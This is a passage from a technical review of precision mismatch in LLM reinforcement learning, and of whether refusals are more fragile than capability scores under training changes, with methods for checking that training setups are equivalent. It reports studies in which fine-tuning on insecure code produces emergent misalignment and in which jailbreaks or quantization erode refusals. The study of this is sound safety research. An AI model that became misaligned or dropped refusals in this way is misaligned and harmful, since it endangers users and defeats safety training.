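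They also trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with GRPO, which makes several updates on the same answers and limits how far each token's probability can move from its old value. That old value can come from either vLLM or the trainer. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. When vLLM wrote the answers and the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, the reward fell to 0.40 within 650 updates, partly recovered, and eventually dropped to almost zero. When vLLM also supplied the old probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. Runs with two other seeds led to the same conclusion.

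Supplying the sampler's probabilities corrects the denominator of the ratio, but the gradient still improves the trainer's version of the model. In the first ten updates of one run, 17.3 percent of tokens changed probability in the wrong direction given their score, compared with none using VeXact.

### Later tests of FP16

Other developers have confirmed part of the FP16 result. Unsloth's *FP16 vs BF16 for RL* reports that FP16 was more stable than BF16 and had much smaller gradients. It also points to a bug in an attention routine on A100 GPUs, the type used for the 1,460-question test. Faulty software may therefore have added to the mismatch in that test.

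Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a simpler test. The model gets a higher reward for shorter answers, so it should quickly learn to write nothing. The table shows whether Qwen3-0.6B did.

| Stored weights | Training arithmetic | Sampler | Learning rate | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
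| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 0.000001 | Yes |

More accurate training arithmetic made things worse when the sampler stayed in BF16. Hugging Face attributes this to GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move. Once a token's probability has changed by more than the limit, commonly about 20 percent, training stops pushing it further in that direction. The probabilities computed in the two formats differed by about 8 percent on a typical token and by more on others, so some tokens had apparently passed the limit before the model had changed at all. The limit doesn't explain the failure with BF16 weights, because the training and sampling formats matched. In that case, updates were probably lost to rounding, since a higher learning rate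 solved the problem.

Zhang and colleagues dispute the FP16 explanation more directly. Their BF16 training run of Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed after about 300 updates, and their FP16 run collapsed in much the same way. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth suppressed the mismatch, which shouldn't happen if the mismatch were a fixed property of the training and sampling programs. They suggest that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where the model amplifies rounding errors.

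Their remedy is to lower the learning rate on a schedule based on a warning sign, a jump in answer length. Around update 100, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They multiply the update number where this happens by 1.8 to get an interval, then halve the learning rate after each interval, down to a tenth of its starting value. This stabilized training in both formats, but they derived the factor of 1.8 from only two models, so it may not hold for others.

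By contrast, Li and colleagues found that the 8-bit sampler's numerical error stayed almost constant during training. Their runs lasted only 40 updates and ended before any such collapse, so both findings could be correct. A small, steady error may bias the updates for a long time before the model reaches a state that amplifies the error.

### When rounding sends a token to another expert

Mixture-of-experts models can turn a tiny rounding error into a large difference. For each token, a small network scores the experts and selects the few with the highest scores. If the last expert selected scores 0.3101 and the next scores 0.3099, an error of 0.0003 can reverse the choice. The token then passes through different weights, and every later layer receives a different input.

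Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that ordinary rounding explains most of the small differences between the programs, while disagreements over experts greatly increase the number of extreme ones. They express the ratio for a token as

ρₜ = p + (1 − p)e^ε

where p is the trainer's probability for the token and ε measures how far apart the two programs are. The same disagreement affects an uncertain token much more than a confident one. If e^ε is 3, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with probability 0.99 and 2.8 for one with probability 0.1. A fixed cap of 2 therefore acts mostly on uncertain tokens, even when the programs disagree no more about them than about others.

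Yu and colleagues instead cap the ratio at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), which sets a tighter limit on tokens with a higher probability p. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school math, with three seeds per method, and tested them on five math benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
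| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Fixed cap of 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Discarding tokens with extreme ratios | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Yu and colleagues' cap | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

FP16 hardly helped, although the FP16 team had reported gains with a base version of the largest model. That team used harder problems and allowed answers of up to 20,480 tokens, and errors can accumulate more over longer answers. FP16 also doesn't guarantee that the trainer and sampler choose the same experts. Another method, routing replay, records the sampler's choices and makes the trainer use them, but the software must store and transfer those choices for every token.

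### What each remedy costs

Importance weighting works with existing software, though some versions need an extra forward pass, which the FP16 team estimates adds about 25 percent to training compute. Choosing a correction is harder because results conflict. The FP16 team's runs collapsed with capped per-token weights but did not collapse when the team discarded whole answers. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, capped per-token weights were the only correction that prevented collapse, and most of the others failed more completely than no correction.

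A badly chosen correction can also do more harm than the mismatch. When Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed cap to 1.13, it affected about as many tokens as their own method, but Qwen1.5-MoE's average score fell to 8.9, far below the untrained model's. An exact reference makes it easier to choose a correction. VeXact's developers found that capping token weights and rejecting answers with a large total mismatch came close to exact agreement.

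FP16 causes almost no slowdown, and common training libraries already support it. However, it needs loss scaling, and very large models may produce values outside its range. It reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it, and the evidence is mixed on whether that is enough to prevent collapse.

Making the trainer and sampler produce bit-identical results removes the numerical mismatch but requires much more engineering. Both programs need kernels that add numbers in the same order, even if they split the model across different numbers of GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* achieves this by summing in a fixed tree order. LMSYS reports that deterministic sampling adds 34 percent to running time in SGLang, a little over half the slowdown of Thinking Machines Lab's original version. Two LMSYS training runs produced identical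 curves, which shows that the runs were repeatable but not that the sampler and trainer computed the same probabilities.

Exact kernels also can't fix a mismatch caused by old weights. To save time, many systems let the sampler continue writing while the trainer updates the model. Li and colleagues separate the two causes by having the trainer compute a third probability, using the sampler's older weights θ_old:

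log π_θ − log μ = (log π_θ − log π_θold) + (log π_θold − log μ)

The first difference comes from the change in weights and the second from numerics. Bit-identical programs make only the second one zero.

### Could the final model change without a collapse?

A run can finish normally and still produce a worse model, which is harder to notice than a collapse. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, uncorrected training raised Qwen1.5-MoE's average from 28.9 to 31.0. A developer who saw only that run would have called it a success, though a better correction would have added more than three points. The standard deviation across seeds was only 0.2 points without a correction and 0.3 with Yu and colleagues' cap.

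Common warning signs can also fail to appear. In VeXact's comparison, the run that later collapsed had a nearly normal KL divergence between the updated and old models for its first 700 updates, even while its reward was falling. The trainer had computed both models' probabilities, so the KL divergence couldn't show the disagreement with the sampler. When vLLM supplied the old probabilities, the reward fell without a comparable spike in the loss.

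Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on a number puzzle for 40 updates, three times per setting, and measured the final models' KL divergence from models trained with an ordinary BF16 sampler. They divided this by the divergence between two independent runs with the BF16 sampler, so a distance of 1 means the models differ as much as two ordinary runs do. Training with the ordinary sampler raised accuracy from 8.2 to 46.5 percent.

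| Correction | 8-bit sampler: distance | 8-bit sampler: accuracy | Old weights: distance | Old weights: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Capped importance weights | 0.7 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Subtracting the drift | 0.8 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Both | 1.1 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

With the 8-bit sampler and no correction, accuracy more than tripled during training, but the final model was far outside the normal spread between runs. Each correction brought the model back within or close to that spread. With old weights, the best result in the table was only about twice the normal distance away but was 14.5 points less accurate. Li and colleagues measured distance on text from the untrained model, so they could have missed differences that appear only in text the trained models write.

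This experiment can't show whether ordinary BF16 mismatch changes the final model, because the reference runs had that mismatch too. Testing this would require several runs with bit-identical programs and several with a good correction, compared on many prompts. The models in this section were trained almost entirely on math and puzzles, where the reward directly measures the behavior of interest, so a change in something the reward doesn't measure could go unnoticed.

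The mismatch can also matter after training. Importance weights improve the model as the trainer computes it, but users get the model as the sampler computes it. The FP16 team calls this the deployment gap and cites the lower performance ceiling of its best BF16 method as evidence, though slower learning could also explain it. Making the trainer and sampler bit-identical removes the gap only if the company serves the model with the same kernels. Moving the model to another GPU type or a compressed format can bring the gap back.

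## Are safety behaviors more fragile than benchmark scores?

Most of the training experiments described so far measured math, programming or general knowledge. Developers who see no change in these scores after turning on an efficiency optimization may assume that the model still refuses the same harmful requests. Many people worry that refusals are more fragile than skills and would change first.

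### A version of the claim that can fail

Suppose a developer trains several models with each of two setups, using different seeds, and the setups differ only in one efficiency optimization. Let R be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and C its score on a capability benchmark. Refusal is more fragile than capability if

|R̄₂ − R̄₁| / s_R > |C̄₂ − C̄₁| / s_C

R̄₁ and R̄₂ are the average refusal rates under the two setups, and s_R is the standard deviation of the refusal rate across seeds, including random measurement error. The capability symbols are defined the same way.

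For example, packing might lower refusal from 90 to 84 percent and a math score from 70 to 68. Refusal falls by three times as many points, but if the standard deviation across seeds is four points for refusal and one point for math, refusal falls by 1.5 standard deviations and math by two. The claim that safety behaviors are more fragile would then be false in this case. A large seed spread in refusals makes the claim harder to satisfy, even though it can sound like evidence of fragility.

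No published study appears to have tested whether an optimization used in training changes safety behaviors more than benchmark scores. The closest one, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), changed how a server grouped requests into batches during text generation and compared the effects on refusals and capability questions. Refusals changed more in some results, but not consistently across models. Models whose outputs were unstable in general also tended to have unstable refusals, and this predicted fragility better than the type of alignment training did. Changing which requests shared a batch had no overall effect in a test that could detect a difference of 4.7 points, though the few changes in refusals were more often toward unsafe answers. The changes disappeared with batch-invariant kernels.

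These results count somewhat against the claim, but the weights stayed the same throughout. Training could still affect refusals in ways that batching doesn't.

### Why refusals might change first

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its reply. It usually goes on to help after opening with "Sure" but rarely does after "I can't". *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned five models on harmful examples and found that the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. By contrast, a math solution may run to hundreds of tokens, and a different word near the start often leads to the same answer.

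Rounding alone can change the first word of a response only if two words are almost equally probable. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared a small Qwen model's most probable tokens when it processed texts alone and in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. At all 62, the top two tokens had probabilities within about 5 percent of each other, which was true of 4 percent of positions overall. Rounding should therefore affect requests that the model is about equally likely to refuse or answer, but not those it is very likely to refuse.

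Refusals are also short and often rare in the training data. An averaging error in gradient accumulation can change the weight of a refusal token 50-fold, and direct BF16 updates may lose more of what the model would learn from rare examples.

Safety behavior can also keep changing after the model has learned its task. The evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model express harmful attitudes on unrelated subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) saved copies of their models during training runs of about 40 updates. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding task after eight updates and showed no significant misalignment, but it was clearly misaligned by the end of training. With GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3 percent of its usual value removed about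 three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 percent of the task performance.

This matters for efficiency optimizations that change how much training a model effectively gets. Packing can cut the number of updates to a tenth, and losing small updates to rounding has an effect similar to lowering the learning rate. Either could leave the task score almost unchanged while altering behavior that develops later in the run. In this example the model would become safer, but it would become less safe if the late-developing behavior were refusal.

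Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, offer some evidence against the idea that safety behaviors are more fragile than benchmark scores. They tried different learning schedules on one narrow task, looking for models that had learned it equally well but were better aligned, and found no strong examples.

Safety may also hold up for a while and then collapse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked how far its weights moved in the direction that harmful training would push them. Early in the run, this distance grew from 0 to 6, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. If a run ends near the point where safety starts to fall sharply, a small difference in how far the weights have moved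 could have a large effect on safety.

Such a collapse doesn't always happen. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets. Safety generally got worse during the first one or two passes through the data and then improved, while task accuracy kept rising.

Most of these mechanisms apply only when an optimization changes the objective or the amount of training. If an optimization changes only rounding, the main reason to expect fragile refusals is that, for some requests, the opening words of a refusal and of a compliant answer are almost equally likely.

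### How much refusal rates vary between seeds

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two sets of 14,624 general instructions, with safety-related questions removed. They used five seeds for each combination of model and data, and gave each resulting model a harmfulness score, the share of 440 harmful requests it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the score of a Llama model after four passes through the data ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, a difference of about 40 requests.

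Part of that range comes from the test rather than the training. The models generated their replies partly at random, and scores varied when Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times. One fine-tuned Llama model refused a hateful request in one reply and fulfilled it in another.

A nine-point range over five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about four points. Ordinary benchmark scores can vary just as much. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, the three least stable language tasks had standard deviations of 3.5 to 4.3 points over five seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found differences of up to 7.7 points in reasoning among their three Greek models. They estimate that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that error bars usually show. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ,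 but it gives no sign that refusals vary more than benchmark scores do.

A proper comparison requires measuring both safety and capability on the same models. Fraser and colleagues did not measure capability, and they note that safety tests need to be combined with capability tests because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

Another of their experiments bears on whether the mechanics of training cause lost refusals. They had the Llama model answer the training questions itself, then trained it on those answers. Harmfulness rose much less than with human-written answers, even though the general method was the same, including 4-bit weights, LoRA adapters and an 8-bit optimizer. This suggests that the content of the data caused most of the harm. But a model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them may have changed its weights less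 consistently in any one direction. The experiment also didn't include a version without the memory-saving methods.

Results on emergent misalignment also vary with the seed. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three more with only one. The seeds didn't necessarily have different effects on those three. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored lower than its secure-code copy with both seeds, by 0.99 and 2.06 points on a ten-point alignment scale. Only the 2.06-point drop was statistically significant, but the difference between the two drops could be chance.

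### Which jailbreaks work on identically trained models

Two models can refuse equally often but refuse different requests. To test for this, Chang and colleagues started from 75 pretrained models with one billion weights each, three seeds for each of 25 mixtures of pretraining data. They ran the same safety training on each model in two separate runs, whose seeds changed only the order of the examples.

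They then sampled 20 replies from each of the 150 resulting models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each prompt, they computed the share of replies that weren't refusals, and they correlated these shares between pairs of models. Because the replies are random, even two identical models wouldn't correlate perfectly, so they corrected the raw correlation r:

r_corrected = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ estimate how well each model's results would correlate with those from a repeat of the same test. If both are 0.95, for example, a raw correlation of 0.90 becomes about 0.95. The table shows the corrected averages for all the data and for the mixture studied most closely.

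| What the two models have in common | All 25 mixtures | Main mixture |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with a different post-training seed | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| The same pretraining data and seed, in separate runs | not tested | 0.844 |
| The same pretraining data, with a different seed | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Different pretraining data | 0.779 | not applicable |

Which jailbreaks work on a model depends mostly on its particular pretraining run. For all 25 mixtures, changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation far more than additionally changing the data did. The effect also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, and when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data with other public examples.

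Chang and colleagues repeated one model's full pretraining run twice with its original seed, on 100 billion tokens. The two reruns had the same starting weights, data order, software and type of GPU, so only GPU nondeterminism could make them differ. After safety training, they correlated at 0.851. Relative to models that shared a pretraining run, a new seed lowered the correlation by 0.171, and nondeterminism alone lowered it by 0.134, almost four fifths as much.

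Fixing the pretraining seed did little to preserve which jailbreaks work. In a further test, sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference. However, these results come from reruns of one model, and the reported uncertainty covers the choice of prompts but not the choice of pretraining run.

Fine-tuning was much more stable. The post-training runs differed in example order, which disturbs training far more than rounding does, and they also used nondeterministic kernels. The correlation was still 0.984, so an optimization that only changes rounding is unlikely to have a large effect on which jailbreaks work. This fits the earlier finding that pretrained networks are often less sensitive to small disturbances than untrained ones.

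Two models can differ on individual prompts even when their results are highly correlated. Of the prompts that got past one model's refusals at least 90 percent of the time, only 75 percent did so on a copy trained with a different post-training seed. Some of this difference is sampling noise in prompts near the 90 percent cutoff. Out of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67 percent of pairs that differed in post-training seed, and in 27 percent of pairs that differed in pretraining seed.

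The result also doesn't cover optimizations that change the objective. Every model in the study went through the same post-training procedure, so the experiment can't show what happens when a training program lets examples attend to each other, gives refusals the wrong weight or drops small updates.

A correlation can't detect a uniform change either. If packing raised a model's chance of complying with each prompt by 10 percentage points, the correlation would still be 1, so the overall rate of non-refusal needs its own analysis. Chang and colleagues attributed 49 percent of the variance in that rate to the pretraining data, 32 percent to the pretraining run and 19 percent to the post-training seed. The last figure is uncertain, with an interval of 11 to 37 percent.

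The post-training seed therefore affects how often jailbreaks work more than which ones work. A single model's jailbreak success rate typically differed by 3.4 points from the average for models trained on the same data. Applying the variance shares to that figure gives a standard deviation of roughly two points from the order of the fine-tuning examples, so two runs that differ only in that order would typically be about three points apart.

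### When refusals change but other scores don't

In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), Lu, Tang and Cavallaro showed that models with almost equal scores can lose very different amounts of refusal in later training. They trained each of six copies of a partly pretrained one-billion-parameter model on a different kind of text for another 500 million tokens. They then gave all six the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models to refuse. Afterwards, the models scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general capability.

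The next stage trained every copy on the same data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. Averaged over three tests, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 points for the copy that had last been trained on ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points for the copy that had last been trained on text about harmful scenarios and why unsafe answers are wrong. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task gave a similar result. Both copies solved about 59 percent of the problems by the end, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points for the first and 6.1 for the second. This 10.8-point gap had a standard deviation of only one point over three seeds.

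This looks like what the fragility claim predicts, since the models were equal on arithmetic but not on refusal. However, one model was trained on a large amount of extra text about safety, so it isn't surprising that refusals differed more than arithmetic. Packing or rounding adds no such text. The effect also shrank to almost nothing when the extra text made up about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data instead of 1 percent.

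The result weakens a common test of equivalence. A developer might fine-tune with and without packing, find equal refusal rates and conclude that packing is harmless. But later preference training or reinforcement learning could still reveal a hidden difference, so the developer would need to test the final models too.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared refusals with text quality after finished models were compressed, using 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, text quality was stable or improved, but refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded weights. Formats with five or more bits changed refusal by less than three points, according to an AI judge.

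The nine cases show that a quality check can miss a serious loss of refusals. They don't show that refusals usually change first, which would also require counting the cases where quality fell but refusals held. The main quality measures compared the model's wording and meaning with reference texts, which is a weak test of skill. In the worst case, Llama 3.2 1B, one of these scores rose by 8.5 points after compression while refusals fell by 68 points. This suggests that the model's writing had changed considerably, in a way that was scored as an improvement.

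*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) used a test of knowledge instead. Four-bit compression lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of medical questions by 1.7 percent, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3 to 30.7 percent, a drop of 6.6 points, or 17.8 percent in relative terms. Relative figures can make small changes look large when a model refused few requests to begin with. Meditron-7B's refusal rate had a larger relative drop, 28.3 percent, but it fell only 2.9 points from 10.2 percent.

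Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that compression can change refusals in either direction. In the 4-bit format tested most fully, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8 percent of a set of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0 percent before compression. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on those prompts. But in a separate test that started the reply with a few words of a compliant answer, the compressed Qwen model went on to give harmful content more often than the original.

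The two quantization studies got different results for the same model, Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar reports that AWQ and GPTQ lowered its refusal rate by 22.7 and 20.9 points. In Kaya's study, AWQ made no significant difference, and GPTQ lowered compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.2 points. The studies used different prompts, judges and quantization software, so a result for one 4-bit version may not apply to another.

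Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Replacing Llama's 4-bit rounding errors with six sets of random errors changed compliance by an average of only −1.1 points, though the change from single sets ranged from −7.3 to +6.5. The real errors at half their size still lowered compliance by 5.8 points, while the model's ability to predict ordinary replies hardly changed. Kaya ran no capability benchmark, so it's unknown whether skills would have shifted too.

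If rounding errors in training have a random direction, they may act like Kaya's random sets and change one model's refusal rate without changing the average across models. But 4-bit compression produces much coarser errors than BF16 arithmetic, so effect sizes measured under compression don't apply to BF16 training.

### How reliable are measurements of safety?

Whether fine-tuning seems to have made a model safer or less safe can depend on the test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues combined 1,840 harmful requests from several sources. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school math, it gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on one set of requests and more often on another, even though the weights and the judge were the same for both sets.

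Changing the judge can have the same effect. One judge checked replies for harmful content, and another checked whether the model had done what the user asked. For Llama 3.2 1B, the harmful-content score often improved during training while the compliance score got worse. This can happen because a reply can answer a harmful request in a harmless way.

Judges can also score a loss of skill as a loss of safety. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy rose from 78 to 87 percent and its harmfulness score rose from 27 to 49 percent. But the model had learned to answer everything, including harmful requests, with a single letter, and the judge labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

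Judges also misclassify ordinary replies. In Kaya's test with compliant openings, the judge counted 21 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, while human labelers counted 38 percent. They often disagreed about replies that the length limit had cut off just as the model began to comply. Rounding to 4 bits raised the harmful rate by 6.2 points according to the judge and by 19.4 points (interval 6 to 33) according to the human labels. Chang and colleagues' judge made the opposite error, missing many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53 percent, which an audit corrected to 28 percent.

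An error that affects both setups equally is less of a problem. If a judge detects only half of all harmful replies, a real increase of 10 points appears as five, but the direction is still right. Chang and colleagues' main result also held when two of the researchers labeled replies without knowing which model had written them. The extra agreement from sharing a pretraining run was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the judge's labels on the same replies.

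Errors that differ between setups are more dangerous. Changing how the loss is averaged can alter the length of a model's replies, so more of them may hit the length limit under one setup than the other. The judge's scores could then show a change in safety when the main difference was in length. Reading a sample of replies from both models, without knowing which is which, would help catch this.

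Measurements of emergent misalignment have similar problems. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original study reported a misalignment rate of 20 percent on eight questions chosen for their interesting answers, but only 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that the rates depend on the judge and on the cutoffs for counting an answer as misaligned, and can fail to distinguish misalignment from lost capability. It compared eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Reformatting data to pack it might therefore change the result even if packing itself has no effect.

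The number and difficulty of the requests also matter. With 440 requests and a refusal rate near 50 percent, the standard error from the choice of requests alone is 2.4 points. The same change in the model also moves a rate near 50 percent more than one near 0 or 100 percent. If training raises the odds of refusing a request by half, a 50 percent chance of refusal becomes 60 percent, but a 98 percent chance becomes only 98.7 percent.

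Jailbreak tests contain many prompts that the model refuses only some of the time, and small changes to the model affect refusal rates most on such prompts. A capability benchmark whose questions the model almost always gets right, or almost always gets wrong, will look more stable even if training changed both behaviors equally. A fair test of whether safety behaviors are more fragile would therefore pair harmful requests with capability questions that the original model gets right about as often as it refuses those requests.

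## What evidence would show that two training setups are equivalent?

Comparing single updates is a faster way to find a mistake in a training program than testing the trained models, even with a well-matched set of harmful requests and capability questions. A wrong denominator or a leaking mask changes the first update, where a developer can detect it in minutes, but it may affect refusals no more than a new seed would. Single updates therefore come first, to show whether two setups use the same formula. Full runs can then show whether the remaining differences, such as rounding or a new grouping of examples, change what the trained models do.

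### Comparing one update

Both setups should turn the same examples into identical tokens and train on the same subset of those tokens. Mistakes here are common. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software for newly released models. With five recent models, the system found 61 problems in three training programs. Thirty-two were silent, meaning that training continued and the loss fell as usual, and 11 of those involved the tokens or the choice of which ones to train on. With GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, the loss left out the marker that ends a reply, so the model didn't learn when to stop.

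The next thing to compare is the gradient on one fixed batch, starting from the same weights and computing in 32 bits. Rounding then affects only the last few digits, so a larger gap points to a different formula. A convenient measure is the relative error

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where g is the gradient with the efficiency optimization and g_ref is the gradient without it. Take the earlier example of a 10-token refusal and a 990-token answer in separate micro-batches, and suppose that their average gradients per token are equally long and at right angles. A token mean weights these gradients by 0.01 and 0.99, and a mean of means weights them by 0.5 each. The relative error is 0.49 × √2/0.99, or about 70 percent, which is far too large to be rounding.

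The developer should then repeat the comparison in the number format used for training, because some faults appear only in that format. *Numbat* (2026), which describes a machine-learning framework written from scratch, reports that three small deviations from a reference program together froze mixed-precision training. A 32-bit control run recovered within seven updates, which hid the problem.

With 16-bit arithmetic, the comparison needs a threshold. Wen and colleagues measure ordinary noise by running the unchanged setup twice and by running the reference in both BF16 and FP32. A part of the model fails the check if its relative error is more than four times the larger of the two. In setups with no known fault, the error was at most 3.44 times the noise, and in faulty setups that failed the check, it was at least 4.35 times. The second figure excludes any faulty setups that passed, so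 it doesn't show how many faults are too small to detect.

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold by changing the reference program's input by about one rounding step and measuring how far its intermediate results move. The paper tests this on a bug in software that splits a model across GPUs. The loss took 4,000 updates, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3 percent from the correct loss. Comparing intermediate results exposed the bug after one update, in 54 seconds.

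Gradients that match on one batch may not match on others, so the test batch should include very short and very long examples. The developer should also repeat the test for each combination of settings that the real run might use.

### Changing the neighbors and the micro-batches

The leakage test described earlier changes one token in the first packed example, but rounding may hide the influence of a single token. Replacing the whole example with another of the same length is a stronger test. If nothing leaks, deterministic kernels should produce bit-identical outputs for the rest of the row, so the comparison needs no threshold.

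This test can miss wrong position numbers, because those numbers don't depend on what the first example contains. Comparing each example's outputs in the packed row with its outputs when run alone can reveal such mistakes, at least in models where absolute positions matter. Neither test shows that each example has the right weight in the loss.

A developer can test whether a setup weights tokens correctly by processing the same 16 examples as one micro-batch of 16, four of four, or 16 of one, and comparing the resulting updates. The examples must have different numbers of trained tokens, because with equal numbers, averaging the micro-batch means gives the correct update and the test would miss the error. Two splits can also produce the same wrong update, so at least one must be checked against a separate calculation.

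The developer should measure the gradient where the optimizer receives it, because in the DeepSpeed bug most gradients never reached it. Adam largely cancels out errors in the gradient's scale, so comparing only the new weights can miss them. Wen and colleagues check the optimizer by recomputing its update in 64 bits. In one setup with direct BF16 updates, 92 percent of the sampled weights that should have changed kept their old value. The researchers also insert deliberate faults into some tests to confirm that the tests detect them.

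Comparing the loss at the first update is a poor substitute for these checks. The loss check in *ATTUNE* accepted all 460 legitimate runs in its trial, but it also accepted runs in which GPUs failed to combine their gradients. Training on tokens shifted by one position changed the first loss by only 2 percent, about as much as the largest legitimate change.

### Short runs and independent programs

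Comparing the setups after one update can't reveal errors that build up or appear only after a restart. In one case Wen and colleagues found, the optimizer lost its count of updates when training resumed from a saved copy. The loss then differed by up to 3.7 percent from that of an uninterrupted run, while uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02 percent.

Comparing a short run with the same run in an independent program can expose such errors. Limozin and colleagues confirmed their bug fixes this way. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) tested the approach on a complete fine-tuning run. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-0.6B on 168,574 clinical questions and answers in both PyTorch and Numbat, which share no code. Before training, both programs gave the same held-out loss to six decimal places. Over 10,536 updates, the losses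 differed by 0.134 percent on average.

The comparison revealed 17 faults, although all the usual training metrics had looked normal. The most harmful fault was that the training text used a generic chat template instead of Qwen3's own. Correcting the template changed the held-out loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much as correcting two arithmetic faults.

Tran and Dang also argue that the remaining difference was unbiased, because it changed sign 12 times over 42 measurements. Independent signs, equally likely to be positive or negative, would change about 20 times. Neighboring measurements come from the same two slowly changing models, so they provide much less evidence than 42 independent ones would. Tran and Dang used only one seed and acknowledge that, without knowing how much ordinary runs vary, they can't say for certain that 0.134 percent is small.

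Comparing independent programs is most useful for finding mistakes in the parts they don't share. Tran and Dang also controlled Numbat from several programming languages, but these versions used the same kernels, so their agreement was no evidence that the arithmetic was correct. The comparison did test the separately written training loops.

Comparing the losses of two setups can also reveal a difference that checks for stable training miss. One program loaded gpt-oss-20b with some of its weight matrices transposed, so that rows became columns. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss fell steadily and the run passed Wen and colleagues' checks for stable training. At least 16 of their 32 silent problems occurred in runs that passed such checks.

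### Tools for finding silent errors

TTrace automatically compares an update run on many GPUs with the same update run on a single GPU. It found 11 known bugs and three new ones in NVIDIA's training software. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, which infers rules from the recorded behavior of well-tested example programs and checks whether another program follows them, so it doesn't need a reference for the run it is checking. One such rule is that certain weights should stay identical on every GPU.

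That rule would have helped the developers of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. A bug limited the size of some gradients on one GPU but not on the others, so copies of the weights that should have stayed identical diverged. The developers didn't notice for ten days because the loss looked normal. In a small reproduction, merging the diverged copies raised the test loss by 4.7 percent after 4,000 updates.

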